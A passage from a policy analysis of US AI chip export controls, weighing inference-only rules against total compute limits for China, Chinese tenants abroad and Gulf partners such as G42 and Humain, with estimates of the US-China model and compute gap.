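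The model supports this reply. If China is allowed 100 chips in total, it can still use all of them for a frontier training run, but each chip used for training is one that factories and hospitals cannot use. A cap tight enough to constrain training therefore also constrains ordinary services, unless Beijing sacrifices one for the other.

Washington has nevertheless moved in this direction since Leicht wrote. Its cap on H200 sales to China and the November rule both count chips used only to serve models. Chinese officials therefore have less reason than in 2025 to believe that American policy targets only frontier training, whether or not they escalate as Leicht fears.

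A total cap would also be incomplete. The US government can refuse to export American chips, but it cannot directly limit how many Huawei makes, and it could not count smuggled chips unless it found them.

As a compromise, the United States could permit inference imports only as fast as Chinese demand for services grew. If demand rose from 60 to 70, ten imports would leave training capacity at 40. But American officials cannot observe how much inference Chinese companies would have run without the imports, and the companies would have a strong incentive to overstate it.

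### Freed Huawei chips as exports

Leicht's main doubt about H20 exports is that China could also sell the chips it frees. A Chinese alternative to American technology would have to run on Chinese-built hardware, because a product that depended on Nvidia would remain partly under American control.

China cannot use the same chip both to train a model at home and to fill an order abroad. Suppose that 60 imports free 60 Huawei chips and China exports 30 of them. If they train as well as the others, training capacity is 70 instead of 100. Critics of inference exports therefore should not count both the added training and the added exports in full. The worse Huawei's chips are at training, the less training capacity China gives up by exporting them. Chips that train poorly may still suit foreign customers that only want to run finished models.

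Leicht assumes that each imported H20 frees one comparable Huawei chip. Unmet demand would reduce that number, as it does for training. Asia Times reports that Beijing responded to the H200 approval by asking large technology companies to consider domestic chips first, which suggests that it was more concerned with securing a home market for Chinese chips. Garcia Herrero notes that AI chip designers compete with phone and car chipmakers for limited capacity at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer.

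The potential exports would also start from a low base. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, using figures from Stanford's AI Index, reports that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Huawei had a small but growing share. A few hundred thousand freed chips would not soon change these global shares much, but they could equip a country that wanted an alternative to American suppliers.

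### The same substitution in the United States

American companies can also free American power and chips for training by serving some users from partner countries. At home, they are often short of electricity and data center space as well as chips, and CSIS considers it "neither practical nor expedient" to keep all AI infrastructure on American soil as demand for computing grows.

Serving users from chips abroad lets a company train on more chips at home if the bottleneck is American power, but not if it is chip production. Suppose a company has enough power at home to run 100 chips, and uses 60 for serving and 40 for training. If it can buy 30 more chips but has nowhere in the United States to run them, it can install them abroad for serving and train on 70 at home. If it can buy only 100 chips in total, sending 30 abroad leaves 70 at home, and 30 of those still have to serve users, so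 the company still trains on 40.

As in China, the effect is smaller when the chips serve new demand. A data center in the Gulf frees capacity at American sites only to the extent that it takes over their existing traffic, rather than serving local customers the company would not otherwise have had. The effect could still be considerable, because OpenAI used about half of its computing power for serving in 2025. With that split, moving half of the serving abroad would increase the capacity available for research at home by 50%, if the company could replace the chips it sent away.

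The November rule may already be shifting capacity from Chinese companies to American ones. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for about 32% of live data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and possibly as much as 63%. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, said Asian operators are trying to find US customers for their capacity (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to Liquid Compute's index, cited by The Business Times.

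If American companies take over these chips and use them to serve Asian users, China loses training capacity and the United States gains some. But a 7% fall in price over a few weeks is only an early sign, and operators may not find American tenants to replace all their Chinese ones.

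## American models served from partner countries

The largest sites planned for serving American models abroad are in the Persian Gulf. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can offer money and cheap energy, and they want American chips enough to accept conditions. An inference-only rule should be easier to apply there than in China, partly because both governments have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Yet no public term in the agreements, licenses or rules for either country sets a general limit on frontier training.

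### Planned capacity and the first chips

The American and Emirati governments presented plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium building it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* reported soon after the visit that the campus could eventually hold 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. The UAE would be able to buy the equivalent of 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Saudi Arabia was to get about 1 gigawatt of computing power, starting with 18,000 chips.

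The first stage in Abu Dhabi is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025), the Emirati ambassador to Washington, said that 200 megawatts were planned for 2026. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* later gave a figure of 250 megawatts and noted official estimates as high as 500. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* again gave 200.

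The chips arrived slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That many chips would use about 70 megawatts, based on the Middle East Institute's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 100 megawatts according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Humain received some chips in December 2025, and the UAE had its first batch by May 2026.

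An order of 35,000 GB300s is small compared with the Gulf's plans, but at the rate Artificial Analysis measured, the chips could run about two million coding agents. They could also complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days, if each does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and runs at 40% of peak.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS loosened its licensing rules for the UAE on July 10, 2026. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who may now receive advanced chips there without a license: Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense; G42 and its affiliate Core42; and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. Anthropic, which had publicly supported the diffusion rule, is not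 on the list, but any company can ask to be added and should get a decision within 30 days.

Saudi Arabia, like Israel, is not in the favored group of countries that the UAE joined (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Humain therefore still depends on licenses.

The July rule sets no conditions on training or inference and does not specify which models a recipient may run. Covington's *US Department of Commerce grants the UAE additional license exception eligibility* (2026) explains that the older license requirements still apply to chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies, and to training models on those companies' behalf for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither requirement covers an Emirati company training a frontier model for its own commercial use.

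The November 2025 authorizations might limit training, but outsiders can't check. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them, and two months later the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish them. G42's announcement of its approval, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, describes a campus for computing capacity and "low-latency inferencing", but this is a business plan and not a binding commitment. At least one American official told reporters in 2025 that the UAE might have the world's most powerful AI training facility by 2029.

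Just Security calls the access G42 gained in July "near-unfettered" and warns that Chinese companies could now use Emirati data centers remotely, because the limits on such use were conditions of licenses G42 no longer needs. The November 2026 rule should close much of that gap, since its threshold for Chinese customers, about 200 GB300s, also applies in the UAE. The rule does not limit G42's own use.

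### Who could start a training run, and who could stop it

It was unclear in 2025 how G42 and the American companies would divide control of the campus. Just Security considered the possibility that G42 would own all of it and American companies would have the exclusive right to rent their part. The owner of a building controls its doors and power supply, while whoever runs the software decides what the chips compute, so different companies could control the building and the computing. The table compares three arrangements.

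| Operator | Who could start a training run | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| American company | The company, or a customer renting whole machines | The company, by its own choice or on Washington's orders; the host, by cutting the power |
| Local company under license | The local company, or a customer renting whole machines | The local company or the host government; Washington only indirectly, through the license |
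| Host government | The government | The government |

Under the first arrangement, Washington can enforce orders on the company because its executives and most of its business are in the United States. The company could still train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi. American officials may not object, but the new weights would be in the Gulf from the start. The host government could also seize the chips, and Just Security suggests it might try if AI became important enough. One proposal, the "data embassy", would place the data at such sites under American jurisdiction. This would settle which country's courts had authority over the data, but would do little to protect it if the host government had already seized the building.

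Humain is the clearest case of a local company under license. BIS can demand reports from it and refuse it more chips. Refusal is a serious threat over several years because chips age quickly, but it works poorly in an emergency because installed chips keep running after BIS revokes a license. A 33-day training run would finish before a shortage of new chips had much effect.

G42 no longer fits into any one row. Its approval to receive chips without a license expires on April 6, 2027, unless it becomes an American company by then or successfully applies to stay on the list. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of it. This would give Washington more legal authority over G42, but much of its hardware and staff would presumably remain in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Il Foglio, *Trump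 lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE*, 2026), so the company would find it hard to refuse an order from the Emirati government.

For Emirati ministries, the July rule comes close to the third arrangement. The Ministry of Defense can import chips and train a model on them without asking the U.S. government for permission. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not have this exemption. The United States could respond by withholding chips or arms, but it would first have to find out about the training. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country, but the rule describes the officer's job mainly as preventing diversion.

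These terms may not last. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the July rule, saying the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump cryptocurrency company. According to Just Security, a change of leadership in Washington could put the decision at risk.

### The weights have to be there too

A company that serves a model from Abu Dhabi must keep a complete copy of the weights there. This is the main risk of serving abroad, because someone who steals the copy gets the result of the training without paying for it and can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. An inference-only rule does not protect against this, since the thief can move the weights to hardware the rule does not cover.

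A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which is small enough to fit on a portable drive. Sending it out over the network would not necessarily look unusual. By Epoch AI's estimates, 35,000 of the latest Nvidia chips serving ordinary chat would produce about 200 million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 800 megabytes per second, so a channel with room for the site's normal output could carry the whole model out in 20 minutes. If the site served coding agents with very long histories, it would produce far less output, and the same theft would take about 14 hours.

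A limit on the whole site's outgoing traffic would therefore be a weak defense, though a limit on each machine could help. Rerunning a sample of the logged replies on trusted hardware could also help, since stolen weights disguised as replies would probably not match the rerun output. Neither method would stop an employee from removing a drive.

The security measures that the UAE has announced deal mostly with access. Al Otaiba promised a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. G42 says its version follows principles from American federal cybersecurity standards and includes staff screening, continuous logging and separation of the regulated chips. G42 also plans to verify where each chip is and who controls it, and to use cryptography to track activity at the "token-level". Screening and separation would make theft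 harder, but G42's description contains no specific commitment on model weights and no mention of a limit on training.

The status of the tracking system is also unclear. G42 says it intends to build the system, while the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says both that G42 is piloting it and that it tracks every token. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it voluntary. If it works, it could show American officials which customers use the chips.

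Microsoft has the most developed private arrangement. When it announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed an assurance agreement covering cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The embassy describes the standards as binding and says both governments advised on them, but the American government was not formally a party. Just Security notes that Washington has had less authority over security in the Gulf since July, because the conditions on earlier shipments no longer apply to new shipments to approved recipients. BIS has also dropped the diffusion rule's control on closed weights, so each American developer largely decides which models to keep there.

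### Missiles and smaller sites

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, and data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets of Iran's retaliation. Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles hit the company's data centers in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also threatened Stargate UAE in a video.

The war has weakened the economic case for building data centers in the Gulf. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security's analysis assumes the war adds a six-month delay, 10% to construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending each year. On those assumptions, which it describes as relatively conservative, a data center in the UAE probably earns less than one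 in the United States. An American company short of power at home might still build there for the extra capacity, but with lower returns and more risk.

By September the UAE was revising the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). A network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single campus, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026).

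Dispersal suits inference much better than pretraining, and users can switch to another site when one is hit. The Iranian attacks may therefore do more to steer the UAE towards inference than any American rule has. The size of the effect depends on how large the new sites are and how they are linked. A site with 35,000 GB300s would still be large enough for frontier training. Dispersal also makes weight security harder, since each site that serves a model must store and protect its own copy.

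### What the hosts want

Gulf governments want to sell AI as well as use it. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, and Middle East AI News reports that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. The Middle East Institute says American companies could serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf.

Serving models close to users reduces delay only slightly. A round trip to an American data center might add a fifth of a second, while generating a 1,000-token reply at 35 tokens per second takes nearly half a minute. Voice assistants need the shorter delay, but most chatbots and coding agents do not. Available power and a friendly government probably matter more than proximity to users in choosing where to put a data center.

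An inference-only rule would permit all of this business, as well as the agreements that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in autumn 2026 with the government, state investors and energy companies. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes these agreements as part of a wider deployment across the country. Regional funds were reportedly discussing an investment in OpenAI at the same time, so the host country may end up owning part of its supplier.

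A rule against training would conflict with the ambitions of Gulf officials, who in mid-2025 expected American chips to let G42 and Humain train their own frontier models. They have since become more cautious. Saudi officials were emphasizing applications over new models even before the war, and most recent deals apply existing technology, for example in banking and industry. The region is also short of specialists. One workforce report estimated that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent had studied in the country.

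A ban on frontier training might do the Gulf states little harm in the next year or two. But they may not want to give up the option to train frontier models permanently, especially if that means depending on a supplier that can change its mind. Al Otaiba says the UAE is "not hedging" on American technology. But the UAE's investment company MGX has put more money into a Paris data center built around the French developer Mistral, which Just Security reads as a sign of interest in alternatives to the American and Chinese systems.

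A ban limited to frontier training gives hosts much less reason to look elsewhere than a ban on all training. The model in the earlier worked example, with 100 billion active weights and 15 trillion training tokens, would take about three days to train on 35,000 GB300s. A national model of that size, trained mainly on Arabic text, would be far below a limit of 10^26 operations. If the rule forbade all training, the host could not build even that model or fine-tune an existing one.

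### What China can offer instead

The Trump administration partly justified the Gulf deals by saying that China would sell the chips if the United States did not. The figures available in May 2025 gave little support to this claim. Just Security cites public estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and would make 300,000 in 2025, along with 100,000 of the newer 910C. China's expected output for 2025 was smaller than the UAE's annual allowance of American chips, and each Chinese chip was much weaker.

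Malaysia planned to deploy only 3,000 Huawei AI chips in what would have been their first deployment outside China. The UAE's allowance works out to about that many chips every two days.

These estimates are more than a year old, and Just Security acknowledged that SMIC might have more capacity than public reports suggested. Still, China itself was short of chips, so the Gulf states could not have replaced American hardware on the scale they planned. A small country that wanted a few thousand chips for a national model could more plausibly turn to Huawei, and an American training ban would give it a reason to. The risk of losing customers to China is therefore greater among smaller partners than in the Gulf, where most of the chips would go.

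### Chinese models on American chips

China can compete in the Gulf without selling any chips. The operator of an inference-only site could download the latest published model from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI and serve it to the whole region. The restrictions on Chinese customers would not apply, because no Chinese company needs to be involved.

A training ban might even encourage hosts to use Chinese models. A host that cannot build its own frontier model can buy access to a closed American one, which the supplier can withdraw, or run an open one, which nobody can take back. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, reports that Xiao said "frontier open models are essential" when G42 joined the alliance. The statement does not endorse Chinese models, but a company with that view will be tempted to use them if Chinese developers continue to publish better weights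 than American developers do.

Whether this would defeat the policy depends on whether Washington wants to spread American chips or American models. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whichever model it runs, and the host still has to come back for the next generation. The Middle East Institute's argument for expanding American computing capacity abroad is mostly about hardware. But developers in the region would learn to build on Chinese models. Just Security suggests that Beijing hopes to draw countries in by pairing Chinese models with small clusters of Huawei chips. Serving those models on Nvidia chips would draw countries to Chinese software without China having to supply the hardware.

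The United States could list the models that a site may serve, but the list would be hard to write. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model, and a ban on Chinese weights would have to specify how much further training makes a model American. Inspectors could recognize an exact copy of a forbidden model from a fingerprint of its weights, but even light fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. Host countries would also resent the US government choosing the software for their ministries and hospitals, especially while American companies can use the same Chinese models at home. A better open American model would probably achieve more than a list.

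Dividing the chips by owner is less intrusive. Under the 2025 plan, four fifths of the UAE's allowance would have gone to American companies. Most of those companies have their own models to sell or host, so Chinese models would have competed mainly for G42's fifth. The July rule does not include that division, and Il Foglio notes that G42 can now buy chips with no publicly stated limit on quantity.

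## Effects of an inference-only rule on the US lead

Whether an inference-only rule helps the United States depends on which lead the US government wants to keep: the gap in months between the best American and Chinese models, the ratio of the two countries' computing capacity, or the share of the world's AI use that runs on American chips and models. For example, a Gulf data center that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips extends the American lead in chips but weakens the American lead in models.

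### The gap between the best models

Analysts measure the US lead in months by checking how much earlier American models reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, shows how rough the method is. It scored 144.6, which OpenAI's o3 had passed on April 16, making the gap seven and a half months. Measured from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came just short of that score on March 25, the gap would be more than eight months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that picking the nearest model above or below always biases the result, and recommends comparing smooth trends fitted to each country's scores instead. Uncertainty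 in the scores is a bigger problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's range runs from about 141 to 147, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that six-point range corresponds to about five months of progress.

From January to May 2026, open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points. At the earlier rate of progress, a gain of that size would have taken seven months, so the frontier was probably rising faster than before.

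The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap using its own benchmarks, which cover five subject areas. In April, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out the previous December.

Results for a single model can differ widely between tests. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it below the leading American models in cyber tests, which included turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder says this fits an earlier UK AISI estimate that open models trail by four to seven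 months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched an American one within 93 days on one index but was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another.

The gap looks smaller when expressed as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. These figures clearly come from different series, and they can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores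 rise. If leading models gain one point a month on a test, a three-point gap equals three months, but on a test where scores have nearly stopped rising, it could equal a year.

Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the 2026 estimates of the US lead. It covers only released models, not those that developers in either country keep for their own use.

### The ratio of computing capacity

One of Epoch AI's two ways of counting chips uses customs records to estimate where they went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had 18% of the world's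 chips by number, but many were less powerful.

The second method estimates who owns the chips, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, while the five largest American cloud and internet companies owned more than 70%. That is a ratio of about 14 to one, but the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

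Neither method counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's. The Institute for Progress estimates that those chips supply 23% of the computing power that Chinese companies use. If so, China's 10% becomes about 13%, and the customs ratio falls to about 5.5.

All these ratios describe training better than serving, because analysts convert chips to H100-equivalents by peak arithmetic speed, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A million H20s would therefore barely change the published ratio but greatly increase the number of users China could serve.

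### The share of the world's use

No single figure covers the share of AI use that runs on American technology, and the partial figures are mixed. American chips provided about 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to the Stanford figures cited earlier. American models also lead in revenue. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

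The Chinese share looks quite different when measured in tokens. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investment firm Wing VC, describes Chinese open-weight models rising from almost nothing to a majority of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all use, because its users can easily switch models and have good reason to compare prices, and because its data excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Revenue probably understates that share, since Chinese models are often cheaper. If a Chinese company charged a fifth as much per token as an American rival and had a tenth of its revenue, it would be processing half as many tokens.

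In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek trailed American models in adoption but had contributed to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. The United States could therefore keep nearly all of the chip market while losing much of the model market. An inference-only rule would not prevent this, because it lets the buyer run any finished model.

### Converting compute into months

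A simple formula connects the first two meanings of the lead. Let R be the leader's effective training compute divided by the follower's, where "effective" means that better algorithms count as extra computation. Let G be the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows in a year. Then:

months of lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(G)

The lead is how long ago the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now. If the leader has 10 times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's compute grows 10-fold a year, the lead is 12 months. If the follower's training capacity rises 2.5-fold, the ratio falls to 4 and the lead to about seven months.

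A rise of that size matches the most generous case in the earlier substitution example, where imported inference chips freed enough other chips to raise training capacity from 40 chips to 100. In the most cautious case, capacity rose from 40 to 55, which would shorten the lead by less than two months.

These results are only illustrative and depend heavily on G. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Multiplying that by the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency mentioned earlier gives a G of 15.

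| Yearly growth (G) | Lead when R = 10 | Lead when R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (more chips only) | 30 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 15 (more chips and better algorithms) | 10 months | 6 months |

Faster progress therefore shortens the lead that a given number of chips provides.

The formula omits copying. With G at 10, a seven-to-one ratio in chips would give a lead of about ten months, which is longer than most of the gaps measured in 2026. Distillation, published research and open weights all let a follower catch up without repeating the leader's computation, and may explain much of the difference. The formula also omits talent. A developer with better researchers gets more from each chip, and a shortage of experienced staff would hold back even a country with plenty of hardware. Total capacity also doesn't show how much each country uses for training.

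The effect of a single shipment also shrinks over time. Suppose imports raise China's training capacity from 40 to 100 this year, then stop, while both countries' other capacity grows 2.5-fold. A year later China has 160 units instead of the 100 it would have had without the imports. The imports now multiply its capacity by 1.6 rather than 2.5, and with G at 10 their effect on the lead has fallen from about five months to two and a half. A policy that allows sales every year therefore has a much more lasting effect than one that allows a single large order.

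### What Chinese developers lose without foreign chips

The most direct evidence on access is Moonshot's forecast, which The Business Times reported in November 2026, that losing all overseas computing would at least double the six months between its major releases. The effect on the American lead depends on how much each release improves on the last. If each improvement stayed the same size but took twice as long, Moonshot would fall another six months behind each year. If it used the longer interval to make a larger improvement, it would lose less ground, though its best model would be up to a year old before a replacement arrived.

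The formula gives a result of similar size. With G at 10, a company that lost half of its effective training compute would fall about 3.6 months further behind. But Moonshot's estimate is a forecast by insiders and assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the November rule still lets Chinese companies rent up to 12 million TPP in a single data center without a license.

Z.AI may have made up for part of its lost computing power through better engineering. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. American safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new chip restrictions could push its launch into early 2027 or later, according to a source cited by The Business Times. On November 23 Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4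 match models three or four times as large.

Kimi K3 is less convincing than it looks as proof that Chinese developers do not need many advanced chips. It is sometimes cited because it came close to the best American models with comparatively little computing power. But Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop K3 and extracted capabilities from American models.

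Chinese hardware would only slowly replace lost foreign capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

### What H200 sales could add

CFR estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and would let it build some of the world's largest AI data centers.

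By Epoch AI's figures, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's computing power, which would mean a total of about two million at the end of 2025. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million H200s would have raised the total to five million, a 2.5-fold increase. The increase is about twofold if the starting total includes Huawei's 2026 output, which China would have had anyway. By the formula, that would shorten the US lead by roughly four to five months, if China put the same share of its chips into training as before.

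Sales on that scale would probably break BIS's rule, which limits shipments of each product to half of what American customers have received. Three million H200s for China would require six million for American customers, but Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips of all kinds in 2025.

Actual sales were far smaller. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter before it halted shipments. If these were all H200s at about $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or 4% of China's stock at the end of 2025. By the formula, this would shorten the US lead by about six days.

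### Four policies in three cases

The table compares an inference-only rule with three alternatives. "Model gap" is the lead in months, "compute ratio" is the lead in computing capacity, and "chip share" and "model share" are the two parts of the lead in use.

| Policy | Chips sold into China | Chinese companies renting in third countries | Partner countries hosting American models |
|---|---|---|---|
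| No limit | Gives up the model gap and compute ratio; supports chip share if Beijing permits purchases | Gives up the model gap and compute ratio, though Washington can still cut off access; supports chip share | Supports chip and model share; leaves the gap with China mostly unchanged unless someone steals weights |
| Inference only | Gives up the compute ratio; protects part of the model gap; supports chip share | Gives up the compute ratio; protects little of the model gap if serving can move; supports chip share | Supports chip and model share; discourages new frontier developers |
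| Limit on total compute | Protects the compute ratio down to the cap, and some of the model gap; gives up some chip share | Protects both in the same way; gives up some chip share | Slows the growth of chip and model share; adds little to the gap with China |
| Full denial | Protects the compute ratio and model gap best; gives up chip share in China | Protects both best; gives up the rental business | Gives up chip and model share for little gain against China |

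An inference-only rule on chips sold into China does not protect the compute ratio, because chips count toward the ratio whether they are used for training or inference. The rule protects the model gap only to the extent that the chips it frees from inference work are poorly suited to training, or that user demand absorbs the new capacity. The H200 policy of January 2026 is closer to a limit on total compute, though a loose one.

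In the earlier rental example, limiting the rented chips to inference reduced the buyer's training capacity from 40 to no lower than 29. With G at 10, the formula converts that to less than two months of added lead. Cutting the chips off completely reduced capacity to 17, which adds about four and a half months. Someone who cares mainly about the model gap should therefore prefer a limit like the one in the November rule, even though it also stops harmless services.

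That protection also reduces chip share outside China. According to a Chosun Biz report that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia has asked its AI server manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Buyers in those countries, some of whom presumably had no Chinese tenants, reportedly can't get servers they had already ordered from Dell and Supermicro, and banks have paused lending for related projects.

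A data center in Abu Dhabi that serves American models to non-Chinese customers adds nothing to China's computing power, so denying it chips would protect very little of the US lead over China. A ban on frontier training in partner countries would mainly prevent new rivals from emerging there. The measured compute ratio can also change without any change in who benefits. If Microsoft installs chips in the Gulf instead of Virginia, the American share falls in Epoch AI's customs figures but stays the same in its ownership figures.

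A total limit would make more sense in partner countries if officials feared that a host might later switch sides. It would reduce what the host could seize or lend to Chinese companies, but it would also leave American services with fewer customers.

### The dependence argument

Supporters of chip sales to China say that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips and software will remain dependent on the United States, and that a ban drives them to Huawei. There is evidence for this. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in official exports after the United States tightened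 controls on the H20.

Sales to China would reduce Huawei's business only if Huawei had trouble finding customers, but in 2026 its constraint is that it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much larger, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. Much of Huawei's recent production relied on foreign components that it had stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

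A company that can sell every chip it makes will not make fewer because a competitor is also selling. Nvidia's sales might matter more towards the end of the decade, when Huawei might have to compete for customers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Until then, American controls on memory probably do more than chip sales to keep China dependent.

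The Chinese government has also acted to prevent dependence, first by banning purchases of the H20 and then by objecting to the H200. Beijing was evidently willing to accept a slower supply of computing power to protect the market for domestic chips. Selling chips to create dependence works only if the buyer doesn't notice the strategy or is unable to refuse them, and neither was true of China.

The argument is weaker still for an inference-only rule, because Chinese chips compete best at inference. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does 4-bit arithmetic at less than a sixth of the speed of Nvidia's B300, but memory bandwidth matters most for writing replies. The 950DT has half the B300's bandwidth, and Epoch AI assumes that it costs about half as much, so the two provide about the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei can make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, but their design shows that it can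 reach the inference market before the training market.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run inference for popular models and are beginning to run training. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Chinese developers still want Nvidia hardware most for training. An exporter that wanted to keep them dependent would therefore sell them training chips, which an inference-only rule forbids.

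### Whether every sale narrows the gap

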